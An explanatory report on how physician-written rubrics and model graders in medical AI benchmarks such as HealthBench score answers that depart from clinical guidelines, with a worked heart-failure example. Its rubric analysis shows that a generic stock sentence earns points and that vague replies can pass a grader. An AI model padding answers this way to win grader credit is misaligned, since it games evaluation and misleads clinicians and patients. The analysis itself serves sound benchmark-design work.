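# How Physician-Written Rubrics Grade Medical AI Answers That Depart from Clinical Guidelines

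## Clinical guidelines, justified departures and rubric grading

Developers often test medical AI systems, which are language models (programs that produce text in reply to text), by grading their answers to health questions against a rubric. Physicians write the rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, and a second language model usually checks the answer against it. This method is hard to apply when the best advice for a particular patient contradicts the advice that suits most patients with the same condition. That general advice comes largely from clinical guidelines. How a rubric should treat a departure from them depends on what guidelines are and how much authority they have.

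### What a guideline is and whom it binds

A clinical guideline is a published consensus statement on how clinicians should usually treat patients with a given condition. Specialty societies and health authorities write most guidelines. They gather the evidence systematically, grade its strength and draft structured recommendations (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*). The work typically takes years, and according to *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), the result sometimes runs to hundreds of pages. It usually includes decision trees, which lead from facts about the patient to a recommended treatment. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) cites a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 bodies and stresses that many of the guidelines conflict.

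Guidelines do not bind physicians professionally or legally. For the United States, the fullest recent statement of the legal position comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Its "restatements" organize the common law in a form that courts may adopt. In 2024 its members approved a restatement on medical malpractice, which defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent in comparable circumstances. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) points out that states may adopt it at different times and to varying degrees, and many courts will for now keep relying heavily on prevailing practice.

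Under the restatement, a guideline counts as evidence, and it counts for more when a physician has followed it than when a physician has not. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. In its example, a physician tells a low-risk woman that she does not need a mammogram every year, in line with the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends one every two years. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she is diagnosed with stage 3 cancer and sues. The physician's compliance with that guideline can be enough for a jury to find no negligence, even if no expert testifies for the defence. If the patient has no expert either, and shows only that the American Cancer Society recommends annual mammograms, her claim fails. She has to show that the physician met no acceptable standard of care, and missing one standard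 does not prove that, because several approaches may be reasonable. Guidelines also often describe ideal care, which is more than the law requires.

Hall helped draft the restatement, so he is defending his own work. His opponents, Stewart and Peck, are plaintiffs' lawyers who find the rule unfair because it lets physicians defend themselves with guidelines but doesn't let patients use guidelines against physicians. Yet they also insist that no court has ever held a guideline to be the standard of care. The two sides disagree about how much protection a physician should get from following a guideline, but neither treats a departure as negligent by itself. Kaul and Khurshid apply this asymmetry to AI, arguing that an answer based on guidelines may be easy to defend without being accurate.

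### Why good clinicians depart from guidelines

Most guidelines deal with one disease at a time, but many patients have several. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity*, a systematic review, describes how Boyd and colleagues applied the guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease. Following all of them would have given her 12 medications in 19 doses a day, plus 14 non-drug treatments. This regimen was potentially harmful, even though each part of it followed a guideline.

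A second ground for departing from a guideline is a drug side effect that someone has mistaken for a disease. If a second drug is then prescribed to treat the side effect, physicians call the result a prescribing cascade. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman, from a published case report, who had heart failure, swollen feet and trouble keeping up with her medicines. Her heart's pumping function had worsened. A guideline-directed answer was to raise her dose of furosemide, a drug that drains excess fluid, and to add new heart failure drugs. Her physician saw that diltiazem, which she was already taking, was causing the swelling. The physician replaced the diltiazem with losartan, lowered the furosemide and added no other drugs, and the treatment succeeded. A decision tree handles such a case badly because the solution is to undo an earlier step.

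Physicians also depart from guidance because of patients' preferences. In a Dutch trial of a computerised prompt to refer (back) patients with type 2 diabetes, one main reason physicians did not follow the prompt was that patients wanted to stay where they were already receiving care. Guidelines can also fall behind the evidence, because years pass between revisions. Kaul and Khurshid criticise a treatment plan from OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, because it followed 2018 guidelines that focus on a widely available proxy measure. The plan used neither the patient's more precise laboratory results nor newer guidelines.

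Sometimes the recommended care is unavailable. In *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, an international survey of physicians who treat chronic hives, the most common reason for departing from the guidelines in Latin America was that some recommendations could not be implemented in the physician's country.

### Two tests for a justified departure

A justified departure is advice that contradicts a guideline's standard recommendation for a reason that is true of this patient and strong enough to change the decision. A physician or language model does not justify a departure merely by mentioning one of the grounds above.

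An answer about the 87-year-old woman could pass one test and fail the other. One answer might advise less furosemide, reasoning that diltiazem caused the swelling. If her record showed that her feet had swollen in the same way before she took diltiazem, that reason would probably be false, and the advice would lose its support. Another answer might give the same advice but cite her vitamin D deficiency, which is real but doesn't affect how much furosemide she needs. A practical way to check sufficiency is to ask whether the standard recommendation would be right again without the cited fact.

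Whether a reason for departing from a guideline is true is usually easier to check than whether it is sufficient, since a chart can often show when a symptom began. Deciding whether the reason is sufficient takes judgement. Two careful physicians could agree that a patient struggles with five medicines and still disagree on whether that outweighs the benefit of a sixth.

A stock justification avoids both tests. It is a general sentence, such as "treatment should take individual circumstances into account", that a writer could attach to any answer and that names no deciding fact about the patient. Because it is true of every patient, it cannot explain why this one should get different advice.

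### How often real care follows guidelines

Departures from guidelines are common. McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, checked the medical records of 6,712 adults in 12 metropolitan areas against 439 indicators, each a specific piece of recommended care, such as a flu vaccine for people aged 65 or over. The patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care, with a range from 78.7% for cataracts to 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Runciman, Hunt and colleagues (2012), in *CareTrack*, adapted the method for Australia and found appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 eligible encounters. Both studies relied mainly on written records, and McGlynn and colleagues estimate that another method might have raised their scores by as much as 10 percentage points.

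The remaining 40-odd per cent could include both bad care and good judgement. Runciman and colleagues tried to exclude justified departures. The nurses who read the records set an indicator aside if the patient had an allergy, a known contraindication or certain other illnesses, so a physician who withheld a beta-blocker from someone with a history of asthma did not lose marks. But the team conceded that it could not list every exception in advance, and encouraged the nurses to use their clinical judgement for the rest. That proved hard to do consistently. When the nurses' trainer reviewed a sample of the same records, agreement on whether an indicator applied had a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A departure made for a sound reason that nobody had written down could easily be counted the same way as an oversight.

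Allowing for such reasons can change measured adherence. In a trial of *a computerised guideline support tool* for professionals who suspect child abuse, researchers corrected their adherence scores for deliberate departures with valid reasons. Adherence was high, and higher than they had expected from earlier research that made no such correction.

Physicians give mixed reasons for departing from guidelines. Of the 339 physicians in *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria* who ignored the guidelines or deviated from them, 43.9% relied more on their own clinical experience, a reason that does not itself concern a particular patient. In *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline*, a survey of general practitioners about eczema, 31.5% on average cited patients' preferences and 29.5% cited recommendations that did not fit certain patients, but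 gaps in knowledge were among the barriers most closely associated with adherence. In *Ways to improve guideline adherence in the emergency department*, nine clinicians had disregarded a guideline because a superior recommended doing so.

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish administrative data to measure adherence to 63 medication guidelines. Adherence was 54.4% among people who were neither doctors nor close relatives of doctors, and 3.8 percentage points lower among comparable patients who were. If ignorance were the main cause of nonadherence, the patients with access to medical expertise should have followed the guidelines more closely. One version of the abstract adds that the gap was larger for recommendations with a weaker clinical motivation, which would fit the idea that insiders know which advice they can safely skip. The published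 abstract omits this finding, so it deserves some caution. The study shows only that something besides ignorance contributes to nonadherence, not that the doctors were right.

A small experiment, by contrast, suggests that some departures from guidelines are oversights. Bergamaschi and colleagues, a team largely at Google, gave nine primary care physicians 200 written patient scenarios and compared their plans with *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that condenses guidelines and other evidence. The physicians' unaided plans matched the guidance in 50.5% of cases. After they saw an AI model's recommendations, this rose to 70.0%, largely because they left fewer things out. If physicians added something once it was pointed out, they probably hadn't omitted it deliberately, although some may simply have deferred to the model.

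### How a rubric grades an answer

A rubric has to score answers that depart from guidelines for good reasons, bad reasons or no reason at all. It is a list of criteria, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points if the answer meets it. For the 87-year-old woman, a physician might write one criterion that awards points for stopping the diltiazem and another that deducts points for raising the furosemide. A colleague who had the heart failure guidelines in mind and had not noticed the cascade might award points for raising the furosemide, so the two rubrics would score the same answer differently.

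The grader is the person or language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A model grader receives only text, consisting of the question, the answer, a criterion and instructions for judging, and returns a verdict. It cannot examine the patient or contact the physician who wrote the criterion. Grader designs vary. Bergamaschi and colleagues built one that compares a whole treatment plan with a reference list and then rates the plan on a four-point scale, from "major deviation" to "adherent / acceptable". They adjusted its instructions using physicians' own ratings.

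Developers adopted physician-written rubrics because multiple-choice tests had become less informative. Early tests of medical language models used questions from licensing exams, on which leading models now score around 90% or higher. These questions also supply the possible answers, which patients and clinicians asking for advice do not. An open-ended answer can be right in many wordings, so a simple answer key will not work, and paying physicians to read every answer from every new model is slow and expensive. With a rubric, physicians write down their judgement once and a model grader can apply it as often as needed. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Writing rubrics is still expensive, which is why Bergamaschi and colleagues automated it by drawing scenarios and reference answers from *BMJ Best Practice*. They acknowledge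 that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from standard care, but still treat the reference work as a shared baseline.

The Australian nurses could mark an indicator "not applicable" when a patient's circumstances made it irrelevant. A rubric's grader can only mark a criterion as met or not met, so whoever writes it has to foresee exceptions or word it flexibly enough for the grader to recognise them.

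Whether that happens depends partly on what physicians write and partly on how the points add up and how the grader applies the criteria. Does an answer earn points for departing from a guideline when the reason is true of the patient and sufficient to change the decision? Does it lose points on criteria that assume the standard recommendation? Can a stock justification earn the credit that a real reason deserves?

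## How physicians write the criteria and how closely these follow guidelines

### How OpenAI built its two benchmarks

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. The model under test writes the next reply in each, and a grader checks it against criteria from a group of 262 physicians. The benchmark has 48,562 different criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Physicians wrote almost every criterion for one particular conversation, so it can name the drug, dose or warning sign that matters in that case.

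The exceptions are 34 consensus criteria, which recur across many conversations and so have to be general. Before OpenAI applied one to a conversation, several physicians had to agree that it was relevant there. Kaul and Khurshid quote one that requires only that an answer "contains no factually incorrect information". This criterion doesn't specify a treatment, so an answer that advises less furosemide for the 87-year-old woman with heart failure could meet it if the grader accepts the answer's facts. A criterion written only for her conversation could instead award points for advising a higher dose.

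HealthBench Professional, which followed in 2026, covers questions that clinicians bring to a chatbot in their own work, including advice on care, documentation and medical research. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA*, a preprint about their company's medical AI system, that OpenAI selected 525 of 15,079 conversations from clinicians. Some are deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer. Physicians reviewed the material in several rounds, and the finished benchmark has 1,135 criteria, or just over two per conversation. HealthBench has far more per conversation, so in HealthBench Professional a single criterion that assumes the standard recommendation can determine much more of an answer's score.

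### How many criteria match a guideline

Kaul and Khurshid measured how many of the 1,135 criteria are grounded, meaning that a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document supports them. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google language model, identified the criteria that do not concern medicine, and Kaul and Khurshid checked those by hand. The model then searched in several steps for a verbatim passage supporting each of the remaining 985.

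| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: a passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| Absent: the guideline has no information on the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| Contradicting: related information in the guideline conflicts with the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| Evidence gap: the guideline acknowledges a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |
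| Not clinical: formatting, requests for more context and similar matters | 150 | Not counted |

After inspecting the results, Kaul and Khurshid presumed that at most 3% were wrong and lowered their claim from 89% to 86%. They do not report the sample or error count behind the 3%. Even if the error rate were three times as high, about 80% of the clinical criteria would still be grounded, so the main finding does not depend on the exact figure.

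The counts for the smaller categories are much less reliable. Three per cent of 985 is about 30 criteria, more than the 28 classed as contradicting a guideline. The paper prints none of those 28. A physician might have written one to reward a justified departure, because the guideline was out of date, or by mistake, or Gemini might have compared a sound criterion with the wrong guideline. The 28 are therefore weak evidence that physicians write criteria for justified departures, and they would be a small share of the criteria even if all of them were such cases.

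The "not clinical" group may include some criteria that support justified departures from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid put context seeking, which means asking the user for missing information, in this group. In the case of the 87-year-old woman, a model would learn about the diltiazem by asking which drugs she takes. A criterion that rewards this question does not contradict any guideline, but it gives credit for getting the information that makes a justified departure possible.

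Grounded criteria can also support departures from guidelines, because authoritative documents contain warnings and exceptions as well as standard recommendations. When Kaul and Khurshid put the woman's case to ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's service for health professionals, it advised stopping or tapering the diltiazem. It cited the drug's official labelling, which warns that drugs of this type can worsen heart failure in patients whose hearts pump weakly. A criterion that rewards stopping diltiazem would probably count as grounded because it could rest on the same warning.

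But the service did not recommend reducing the furosemide. That step depends on recognising the prescribing cascade, which guidelines do not address. A rubric restricted to grounded criteria could therefore reward half of her physician's reasoning and still award points for a higher dose.

### Whether physicians defer to documents

Kaul and Khurshid suggest that the share of grounded criteria is high because physicians, who have both practical experience and knowledge of guidelines, may fall back on the guidelines when they face an abstract grading task. As evidence, they compare their 86% with the 55% to 60% of care that follows guidelines in practice, and conclude that what physicians write for a benchmark may differ from what they do.

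The first percentage is the share of a physician's criteria that a document supports, and the second is the share of recommended care that patients receive. Suppose a guideline recommends ten steps for a patient, and her physician takes five of them and does nothing else. Adherence is 50%. If the physician then writes one criterion for each of those five steps, all the criteria are grounded in the guideline. The two percentages differ by 50 points even though the physician's care and criteria include the same five steps.

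Part of the shortfall in practice also comes from poor care, including oversights of the kind that Bergamaschi and colleagues' experiment suggested. A physician who forgets a blood test in a busy clinic may well remember it when writing criteria at a desk. The criteria would then match the guidelines better than the physician's practice does, for the good reason that the physician had time to think.

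A fairer test would compare the criteria with what physicians recommend in the same cases. HealthBench Professional makes a rough comparison possible because OpenAI also had physicians write answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that these answers scored an average of 0.437 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.481 for the language model GPT-5.4 and 0.590 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. So the criteria include a good deal that physicians leave out when they answer the questions themselves. This fits the idea that people behave differently when they set a test, but it doesn't show that physicians defer to guidelines when they write criteria.

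Physicians may write shorter answers than models do. In *WHBench*, a women's health benchmark (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A short answer can be sound and still miss criteria that a longer one would meet.

The way physicians produce criteria could also favour those that match guidelines, even if no individual physician defers to a guideline. A reviewer can check such a criterion against the guideline, but one based on a colleague's experience is harder to defend, especially over several rounds of review. A short question from a clinician may also lack the fact about the patient that would justify a departure, in which case the standard recommendation may be the only sensible thing to reward.

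Cruz and Rey-Blanco found one sign that the criteria lean towards codified knowledge. They classed 94% of the points their system failed to earn as gaps in specialist knowledge. To close these gaps, they gave the system material such as scoring scales for stomach bleeding and the time limits for dissolving a clot after a stroke. However, this is one company's analysis of its own product, and much of what a specialist knows from experience also appears in guidelines.

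Kaul and Khurshid showed that most criteria agree with authoritative documents, but not why. The agreement affects grading whatever its cause. Only 95 of the 985 clinical criteria were absent from the relevant guideline or contradicted it, so if an answer departs from a guideline for a reason the guideline does not mention, its rubric will seldom contain a criterion that rewards that reason.

### Proposals to tie criteria more closely to guidelines

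Other researchers think that physician-written criteria follow guidelines too loosely. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted the criteria without clearly explaining their priorities. They argue that standards may therefore differ between questions, and that nobody can tell whether a "correct" answer is one that a guideline supports. Kaul and Khurshid's analysis partly addresses the concern about guideline support, although it covers HealthBench Professional and not the original HealthBench, which Chen and colleagues criticise. It does not address the complaint about weights, since a criterion can follow a guideline and still carry too many points.

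#### Criteria generated from graded evidence

Chen and colleagues, from Peking University People's Hospital and the technology company Ant Group, replace physician-written criteria with automatically generated ones. Their first benchmark has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria on non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. To collect sources, they start with a US guideline, add the papers it cites, and follow citations back two more steps. They then freeze this collection so that every criterion has a traceable source.

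A language model turns each question into a structured search that specifies the patient group, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and weaker studies. If it finds too little, it broadens the search, for example to a wider group of patients, while keeping the details that matter for safety. It then summarises the evidence and its certainty under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence. It extracts criteria from this summary, some that award points for essential or helpful content and others that deduct them for errors.

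One class of error is a "suboptimal recommendation (deviation from best practice)", such as choosing a second-line treatment when the first-line one is clearly indicated. The word "clearly" allows for exceptions, and an answer can earn credit for a justified departure if the evidence collection contains the exception. For example, if a trial in the collection shows that patients with a certain mutation do better on another drug, physicians can include that in a criterion. An answer that departs from best practice for a reason not in the collection could lose points.

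The benchmark also leaves out many of the cases that would test this. Chen and colleagues had a language model write patient scenarios and sort them by how well the evidence supported the decision in each, then discarded the unsupported ones. Seven of the 92 questions deal with partly supported decisions. An example of such a decision is how to manage a lung nodule during pregnancy when no guideline gives direct advice. Answering well takes judgement, but it requires filling a gap in the guidance rather than contradicting a recommendation. GPT-5's average score fell from 0.72 on factual questions to 0.45 on these seven, and the other models scored below 0.35.

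Another test in the same benchmark could penalize justified departures. Chen and colleagues add other illnesses, earlier drugs or laboratory results to a question but keep the criteria unchanged, because these additions are not supposed to affect a robust model's answer. A language model writes the additions. Its instructions forbid details that would introduce a new contraindication, but harmless details can be hard to tell from decisive ones. In the 87-year-old woman's record, for example, diltiazem was just one entry in a list of drugs. If a detail like that were added by mistake, a model that correctly changed its answer in response would lose points.

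#### Adherence to a single recommendation

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models' answers agree with guidelines. Its benchmark, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents. For each recommendation, a language model writes a conversation in which a clinician applies it. The researchers cut the conversation off just before the clinician does so and ask the model under test to continue. A grader checks whether the reply is consistent with the recommendation.

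The best of the eight models, GPT-5, followed 63.2% of the recommendations, and the weakest followed 21.8%. In a separate task, the models recognised 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations when they appeared in a conversation. Tan and colleagues conclude that models have learned much more of the guidelines than they apply.

CPGBench scores a reply only on whether it matches the recommendation, so a reply that gives a good reason for different advice fails just like one that overlooks the recommendation. This should seldom matter if the conversations are as intended, because each is written so that the recommendation applies. Clinicians checked a sample of the conversations and judged over 99% of them suitable. But the guidelines come from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and guidelines conflict, so a reply could fail because it follows another country's guideline.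 The adherence rate is a reasonable measure of how often models give standard advice in standard cases, but it doesn't measure whether they recognise exceptions.

A vague reply can also pass. Tan and colleagues describe a recommendation to use tebentafusp, an immunotherapy, for advanced melanoma of the eye. GPT-4o said only that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be options, depending on the case. The grader accepted this as adherence, although the reply did not name the drug or mention any fact about the patient. Tan and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the grading. A specific, well-argued departure from the recommendation would have scored lower in this benchmark.

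#### Guideline alignment as one criterion among many

Maurya and colleagues give guidelines a smaller role. WHBench has 47 questions on women's health, and the grader applies the same 23 general criteria to every answer, using experts' reference answers and a checklist for each question. Two criteria concern guidelines directly. "Guideline alignment" adds 4 points or subtracts 2, with an intermediate level for partial agreement, and "citation / guideline groundedness" adds 3 or subtracts 2. Another criterion, "patient-specific factors", also adds 3 or subtracts 2.

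An answer's raw score can range from −58 to 92, a span of 150 points. An answer that fails both guideline criteria scores 11 points lower than one that meets both, or about 7 percentage points of the final score. Meeting the criterion on patient-specific factors rather than failing it adds 5 points, or about 3 percentage points. If a justified departure from guidelines fails the first two criteria but meets the third, the 5 points offset less than half of the 11-point loss.

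The loss may be larger or smaller than this. If the reference answers follow the standard recommendation, a departure could also fail the criterion for the core clinical conclusion, which makes a difference of 9 points. If the experts departed from the guideline, the answer would keep those points. A grader might also count an answer as aligned with a guideline when it states the recommendation accurately and explains why it does not suit this patient. The name "guideline alignment" allows that reading, but Maurya and colleagues make it less likely by telling the grader to fail an answer on each criterion unless it clearly meets the requirement.

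The instructions don't allow models to ask clarifying questions, so models have little chance to find a reason to depart from a guideline. The benchmark is better suited to catching outdated advice. Twelve of its 47 questions target factual errors or old guidelines, such as thyroid thresholds in pregnancy that changed in 2017. An answer that departs from an old guideline to follow a newer one should score well on these questions.

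#### Keeping track of guideline versions

Mutisya and colleagues (2025) propose tying criteria to version-controlled guidelines, mainly because of changes like that one. Each criterion would refer to a particular edition of a guideline, and the criterion's owner could revise it when a new edition appeared. An answer that relied on newer evidence could still lose points until both the guideline and the criterion were updated, which might take years. Version control would not help the 87-year-old woman, because the reason for her treatment lies in her own list of drugs, which no new edition would contain.

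### What closer ties would gain and lose

Criteria with a traceable source have advantages over one physician's opinion because other physicians can check them and developers can find out which ones need revision. A traceable source also makes it less likely that a physician will write an unusual personal habit into a rubric, which would penalise every model that follows the evidence. If most departures from guidelines in models' answers are mistakes, a benchmark that penalises all departures will still rank models fairly well overall.

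A benchmark whose criteria follow guidelines closely will misgrade answers about exceptional patients. Physicians need advice most when the standard recommendation does not fit, yet a model that never departs from guidelines would score highest. Adding more questions of the same kind would not correct this, because the error would recur whenever a departure was justified.

How a criterion handles exceptions matters a great deal, and is a separate question from where the criterion comes from. A criterion could cite the heart failure guideline and award points for raising furosemide "unless another drug explains the swelling". Its source would be just as easy to trace, and the physician's plan for the 87-year-old woman would no longer miss those points for not raising the dose. But an automatic system that draws only on guidelines will find only the exceptions stated in them, while a physician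 who has treated a prescribing cascade may think of others.

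## How the points add up when an answer departs from the guideline

A criterion that ignores exceptions can lower the score of an answer that departs from the guideline for good reason. The size of the reduction depends on the criterion's points, the other criteria in the rubric, and the rule for combining them into a total score.

### The HealthBench formula

To score an answer in HealthBench, OpenAI adds up the points of every criterion that the answer meets, including those with negative points. It divides this total by the sum of the positive points in the rubric:

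score of an answer = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points

A model's result is the average of these scores over all conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1, so an average below 0 counts as 0.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark in an open collection of tests for language models, applies the same rule. Its example is a woman with type 2 diabetes who is nervous about starting insulin. The rubric has four positive criteria, worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points, and two negative ones, −8 for inventing clinical information and −2 for an overly technical explanation. The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and avoids both faults, so it scores 22/22. If it had invented clinical information, it would have scored 14/22, or 64%.

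Penalties are subtracted from an answer's total but don't change the maximum available points, which the total is divided by. The same penalty therefore lowers the score more when a rubric has few positive points. Losing 6 points lowers the score by 24 percentage points if the positive criteria add up to 25, and by 60 if they add up to 10. This matters for HealthBench Professional, which has very short rubrics and also divides by the maximum available points, as Dixit and Hosseini explain in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026).

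A single answer can score below 0 in HealthBench, and a negative score cancels out credit that the model earned in other conversations. LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark, sets any answer's negative score to 0, so a harmful answer there counts the same as an empty one.

The grader judges each criterion separately, and the formula only adds up the verdicts, so points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. If an answer lowers a drug's dose and gives an excellent reason, the reason does not cancel a penalty for lowering the dose unless the penalty's wording, or the grader's reading of it, allows for that reason.

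### The woman with heart failure

The treatment of the 87-year-old woman with heart failure shows how this can affect a justified departure from the guideline. Ha, Meyer and colleagues published her case in *Optimizing Medications in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* (2021), and Kaul and Khurshid turned it into a question for medical AI services.

Besides heart failure, she had an irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure, low potassium, glaucoma and an unsteady gait. She took aspirin, diltiazem, furosemide, potassium and twice-daily metoprolol, a beta-blocker. A scan showed that her heart's main chamber was pumping out less than 40% of its blood with each beat, which moved her into a category of heart failure for which guidelines recommend four classes of drugs.

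Her physician switched her from diltiazem, which was causing the swelling, to losartan. Lowering the furosemide also helped, because that drug was making her low potassium worse. The physician also moved her to a once-daily form of metoprolol.

OpenEvidence called its plan "guideline-directed medical therapy". It added two drugs, suggested considering a third and proposed doubling the furosemide to at least 80 mg a day. It recommended counselling the patient about missed doses, even though its plan gave her more medicines to remember, and it never advised stopping diltiazem. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare also suggested more furosemide, but only temporarily. ChatGPT for Clinicians at least warned against raising the dose aggressively in a frail woman with low potassium.

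The physician's handling of the swelling is well supported. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) advises stopping a drug that causes a side effect if a suitable alternative is available. *Amlodipine and frusemide*, a study of a related drug that also causes swelling, cites evidence that diuretics such as furosemide may not relieve this kind of swelling. Diuretics can also cause dehydration, low blood pressure and disturbed salt levels. More furosemide might therefore have raised this patient's risk of falling without reducing the swelling in her feet.

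Her physician's decision not to add more heart failure drugs is harder to assess. OpenEvidence's answer cited evidence that one of the missing drug classes reduces hospital admissions and deaths. The woman did well without it, but a single case cannot show that she would have done worse with it. The main argument for leaving it out is that she was already struggling with five medicines. A fair rubric might therefore deduct points for the missing drugs but should not penalise the lower dose of furosemide.

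### Four answers on a constructed rubric

The rubric in this example is hypothetical. It shows what a physician might write if they knew the heart failure guideline well but had not noticed that diltiazem was causing the swelling.

The guideline plan resembles OpenEvidence's answer, except that it stops diltiazem, a step the drug's label would support, and does not mention missed doses. A second version adds the stock justification "treatment should take individual circumstances into account".

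The physician's plan also comes in two versions. One explains that diltiazem caused the swelling, so the woman needs less furosemide, and that once-daily metoprolol should help because she misses doses. The other makes the same drug changes but gives only the stock justification.

| Criterion | Points | Guideline plan | Guideline plan with stock sentence | Physician's plan with its reasons | Physician's plan with stock sentence only |
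|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts all recommended drug classes | +8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the diuretic for the swelling | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops diltiazem | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deals with missed doses | +4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Says that advice depends on the individual | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowers the diuretic despite the swelling | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| **Total out of 25** | | **18** | **21** | **6** | **2** |
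| **Score** | | **72%** | **84%** | **24%** | **8%** |

The physician's plan with its reasons scores 12 points less than the plain guideline plan. It loses 11 points for a single decision, lowering the furosemide dose, because it misses the 5 points for raising the dose and also incurs the 6-point penalty for lowering it. It loses another 8 points for not starting every recommended drug class, but gains back 7 for addressing missed doses and tying the advice to this patient.

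The explanation that diltiazem caused the swelling earns no points, because no criterion covers the cause. The version with reasons scores 4 points more than the version with the stock sentence, all for mentioning missed doses. If the physician had explained the swelling but not mentioned missed doses, both versions would have scored 2.

The stock sentence is worth 3 points wherever it appears. In the guideline plan, it offsets 3 of the 4 points lost by ignoring the missed doses. Without it, the unexplained version of the physician's plan would score −1 and lower the model's average.

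A criterion of this kind is plausible. *ClinConsensus* (2026), by Zheng, Li and colleagues, lists 73 general criteria that physicians consulted when they wrote rubrics for a Chinese benchmark. One is whether an answer helps users understand the limits of uncertain advice, and the example given is a sentence that ends "individual situations may vary".

Small changes to the constructed rubric would not make the two plans score the same. Without the 6-point penalty, the physician's plan with its reasons would score 12, compared with 18 for the other plan. If the penalty stayed, a new criterion for identifying the cause of the swelling would need to be worth 12 points to make the scores equal, which is 1.5 times the largest criterion in the rubric. It would be simpler to reword the two furosemide criteria so that they depend on the cause of the swelling.

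The example shows that a rubric can produce this ranking, but it doesn't establish how often real rubrics do. Different criteria or point values would change the gaps, and a physician who had noticed the side effect could have written a rubric that reversed the ranking. But part of the problem could easily arise in other rubrics. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, a larger share than concern accuracy. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something give a plan fewer chances to earn points when its merit is that it removes something.

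### Criteria that bundle several demands

The 8-point criterion in the constructed rubric is all or nothing. Losartan and the once-daily metoprolol belong to two of the four recommended classes, but the physician's plan gets no credit for them. If the criterion were split into four worth 2 points each, the plan would earn 4 of the 8 points. The total for the version that gives reasons would rise from 6 to 10, while the guideline plan would stay at 18.

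Dixit and Hosseini tested what such a change does to real benchmarks. In HealthBench Professional, 372 of the 1,135 criteria use the phrase "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". When a criterion listed several requirements, the researchers made each one a separate criterion and divided the points equally among them. They left the rest of the rubric unchanged and had the same model grade the same answers again.

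They expected splitting to raise scores for "all of" criteria, because an answer could then earn partial credit, and to lower scores for "at least one of" criteria, because an answer that met only one demand would no longer get all the points. If the grader had merely become stricter between the two rounds, scores would have fallen for both types.

As expected, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores in the conversations that had them. The drop was 8.4 percentage points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the answers, and 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. Splitting "all of" criteria had the expected opposite effect, raising scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. Across the whole benchmark, the drop was only 3.1 to 6.0 points and the rise only 2.7 points, because many conversations had no such criteria.

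Penalties work the other way. An answer that has one of several listed faults takes the whole penalty if the criterion says "at least one of", but only part of it if the criterion is split into one for each fault. In MentalHealthBench, splitting all the bundled criteria raised most models' scores, by up to 1.75 points. Penalties make up 53% of its "at least one of" criteria, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. A bundled penalty could be especially harsh on a justified departure. If the constructed rubric deducted 6 points for "lowering the diuretic or delaying a recommended drug", the physician's plan would lose all 6 points for including either step.

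When the researchers compared six models on HealthBench Professional with all the bundles split, every model's score fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, and the ranking stayed the same. This is reassuring for anyone who uses the benchmark to choose between models, but it is little evidence of how well the benchmark grades justified departures. The ranking rests on averages over 512 conversations, so a few badly graded exceptions might not change it.

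Bundling can also keep an answer that departs from the guideline from losing points. A criterion might award 5 points for doing at least one of two things: raising the diuretic dose or identifying a drug that could explain the swelling. Both the guideline plan and the explained version of the physician's plan would get full marks. Splitting the criterion would give each plan half the points, as though a good answer had to do both. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be exactly what a physician meant, and that clinicians would have to decide which version grades answers better.

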